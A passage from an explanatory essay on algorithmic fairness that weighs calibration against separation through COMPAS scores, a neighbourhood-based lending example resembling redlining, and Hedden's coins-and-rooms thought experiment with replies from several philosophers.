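Hellman objects that this is a requirement on belief, while fairness mostly concerns action. In her example, a bat gets into a house and a doctor recommends rabies shots for the baby, even though infection is very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. The decision depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as on the probabilities. She also imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. The difference in accuracy doesn't show whether the exam is unfair to men, because that depends on whether the errors raise or lower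 their grades.

One reply is that COMPAS scores overstate women's risk relative to men's. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than half of women with a score of seven reoffend, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who score seven reoffend about as often as men who score five. A judge who uses the same cutoff for both will detain some women while releasing men who are more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

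Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. One possible answer is that courts and banks treat a score as a probability when they act on it, while few employers treat an interviewer's impression that way.

Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated by race and by sex may not be calibrated for Black women. If sufficiency must hold for every possible group, including the people who will repay, only a perfect predictor can satisfy it. A defender of sufficiency must therefore say which groups matter morally, as the law does with its list of protected attributes.

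### Lending by neighbourhood

A lender can discriminate with calibrated scores, as the earlier lender did by giving everyone in group b the same score. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that discriminates against Black applicants without using race, by ignoring income and credit history and scoring people by postal code alone. If Black and white residents of the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated within groups. The bank can still reject most Black applicants if most of them live in areas with high default rates. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

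For example, suppose half of group a in the lender's population lives in Northside, where 75% of residents have a steady income. The other half of group a and everyone in group b live in Southside, where 25% of the residents from each group do. These figures match the original loan example. With its repayment rates of 80% for people with a steady income and 20% for people without one, the overall rate is 65% in Northside and 35% in Southside.

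A lender that scores by neighbourhood gives everyone a score of 0.65 or 0.35, and both scores are right for each group. With a cutoff of 0.5, it approves everyone in Northside, including people with a 20% chance of repaying, and rejects everyone in group b, including the quarter with an 80% chance. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that an investigator who controlled for neighbourhood would find no sign of discrimination, because the lender treats both groups alike within each neighbourhood.

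Defenders of calibration can accept that it is not enough for fairness and still hold that it is necessary. They can also require the lender to use the information it has. An auditor with the income data could detect a failure to do so by comparing expected squared losses, which are 0.2275 for the neighbourhood score and 0.16 for the income score. A test for separation would be less useful because the income score fails it too.

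Requiring sufficiency of decisions instead of scores raises another difficulty. If a lender selects a group's applicants from the highest score downwards, its precision for that group can't fall below the group's base rate. So if 85% of one group would repay and fairness requires a precision of 80% in both groups, the lender must pass over some of the first group's most reliable applicants. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* proves that under predictive parity, the most profitable rule can select the least promising members of a group, and it is hard to see how fairness could require this.

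### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness doesn't require a criterion if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate it. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines that each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and that people are then randomly divided between two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as the score and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5.

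In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

| Hedden's example | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Mean score among heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Mean score among tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
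| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads, among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant feature and predicts as well as anyone could. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. But it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including equal error rates, predictive parity and Hellman's equal error ratio, even though the base rates are equal. Only calibration within groups remains a possible requirement. He doubts that calibration is enough for fairness, and accepts that violating the other criteria may be some evidence of unfairness.

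Hedden acknowledges that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and the room doesn't influence how a coin lands. He replies that a single case is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. He also considers a version in which people acquired their features unfairly before being randomly divided into rooms, and argues that the algorithm still treats nobody unfairly on account of their room. But the injustice in that version is unrelated to the rooms, whereas racial injustice affects people because of their race.

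*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. Predictions about people usually rely on data about other, similar people, whereas a coin's label describes only that coin. The four argue that this difference matters morally, so criteria that are unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for most predictions about people. Hedden extends the coin case to loans and crime, but this doesn't answer their argument, because he assumes that each score is the individual's own probability of the outcome.

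### The coins under label shift

Hedden's example is a case of covariate shift, because the rooms contain different coins but coins with the same label land heads equally often in both rooms. The example is a sound objection to separation as a universal requirement, but calibration would have held for any distribution of coins, since the optimal score always satisfies sufficiency under covariate shift.

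In a label-shift version of Hedden's example, the coins have already landed, with heads for half the people in room A and a fifth of those in room B. A blurry camera reports heads for 80% of the coins that show heads and 20% of those that show tails, in both rooms. An algorithm that uses only the camera's report gives scores of 0.68 and 0.12, as the group-blind clinic does. It satisfies separation but violates calibration within rooms. If this algorithm is perfectly fair, then by Hedden's test, fairness doesn't require calibration either.

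A defender of calibration can deny that the camera-based algorithm is fair. Unlike Hedden's algorithm, it isn't the best available, because adding the room as an input would improve its predictions. But if the camera misreports two people's tails as heads, the improved algorithm gives 0.8 to the person in room A and 0.5 to the person in room B, purely because of how other people's coins landed. Hardt and colleagues said that a score of this kind seems to be profiling.

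In a footnote, Hedden discusses a related case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. A calibrated score must then use the room. He suggests that this may be a real dilemma, but if one requirement must be given up, he would give up blindness to the group rather than calibration. The labelled coins can't support that choice, which rests on his separate argument that a score should be equally good evidence in every group.

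Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others, so an example that favours one criterion can't establish a general rule. The two coin examples fit this view. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a compromise called Spanning, a weaker criterion that follows from calibration and keeps some of its attractive properties. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. However, someone who thinks fairness requires full calibration has no reason to accept Spanning in its place.

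### Accurate predictions of unjust differences

Suppose that past discrimination in schools and hiring has left fewer people in group b with a steady income. The lender's score is still accurate and still satisfies sufficiency, but it may be unjust because of that discrimination.

Corbett-Davies and Goel say that fairness requires neither criterion. They accept that differences in reoffending result partly from past discrimination, but consider it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying those differences. Altering the scores would not remove the differences and could lead to worse decisions. Hedden likewise attributes the unfairness to society or to how people use the predictions, rather than to the algorithm. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city could keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes. Similarly, a government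 could pay reparations or reform criminal justice, and a lender could keep accurate scores but set different cutoffs for different groups.

Hellman replies that using an accurate prediction can compound an injustice. Suppose people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts a prisoner's childhood abuse against him makes no factual mistake, but it keeps him in prison partly because someone wronged him. The same happens when bad schools leave Black pupils with less education and a risk tool then counts that against them. She thinks this is a moral reason to hesitate before using such data, though other reasons may outweigh it.

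Separation wouldn't solve this problem. If childhood abuse were equally common among Black and white prisoners, the parole board could have identical error rates for both and still hold the abuse against its victims. Data on features, groups and outcomes also can't reveal the injustice, since a difference in income looks the same in a lender's records whether it arose fairly or not.

Fairness also depends on what the prediction is for. Accurate scores lead to more treatment for a group in which polluted housing has made a disease more common, but to fewer loans for a group that discrimination has made poorer. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, draws a similar distinction in criminal justice. She argues that a risk can't justify coercion if the authorities can't measure it without racial distortion, and that if they can measure it reliably, they should respond with support rather than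 restraint whenever possible.
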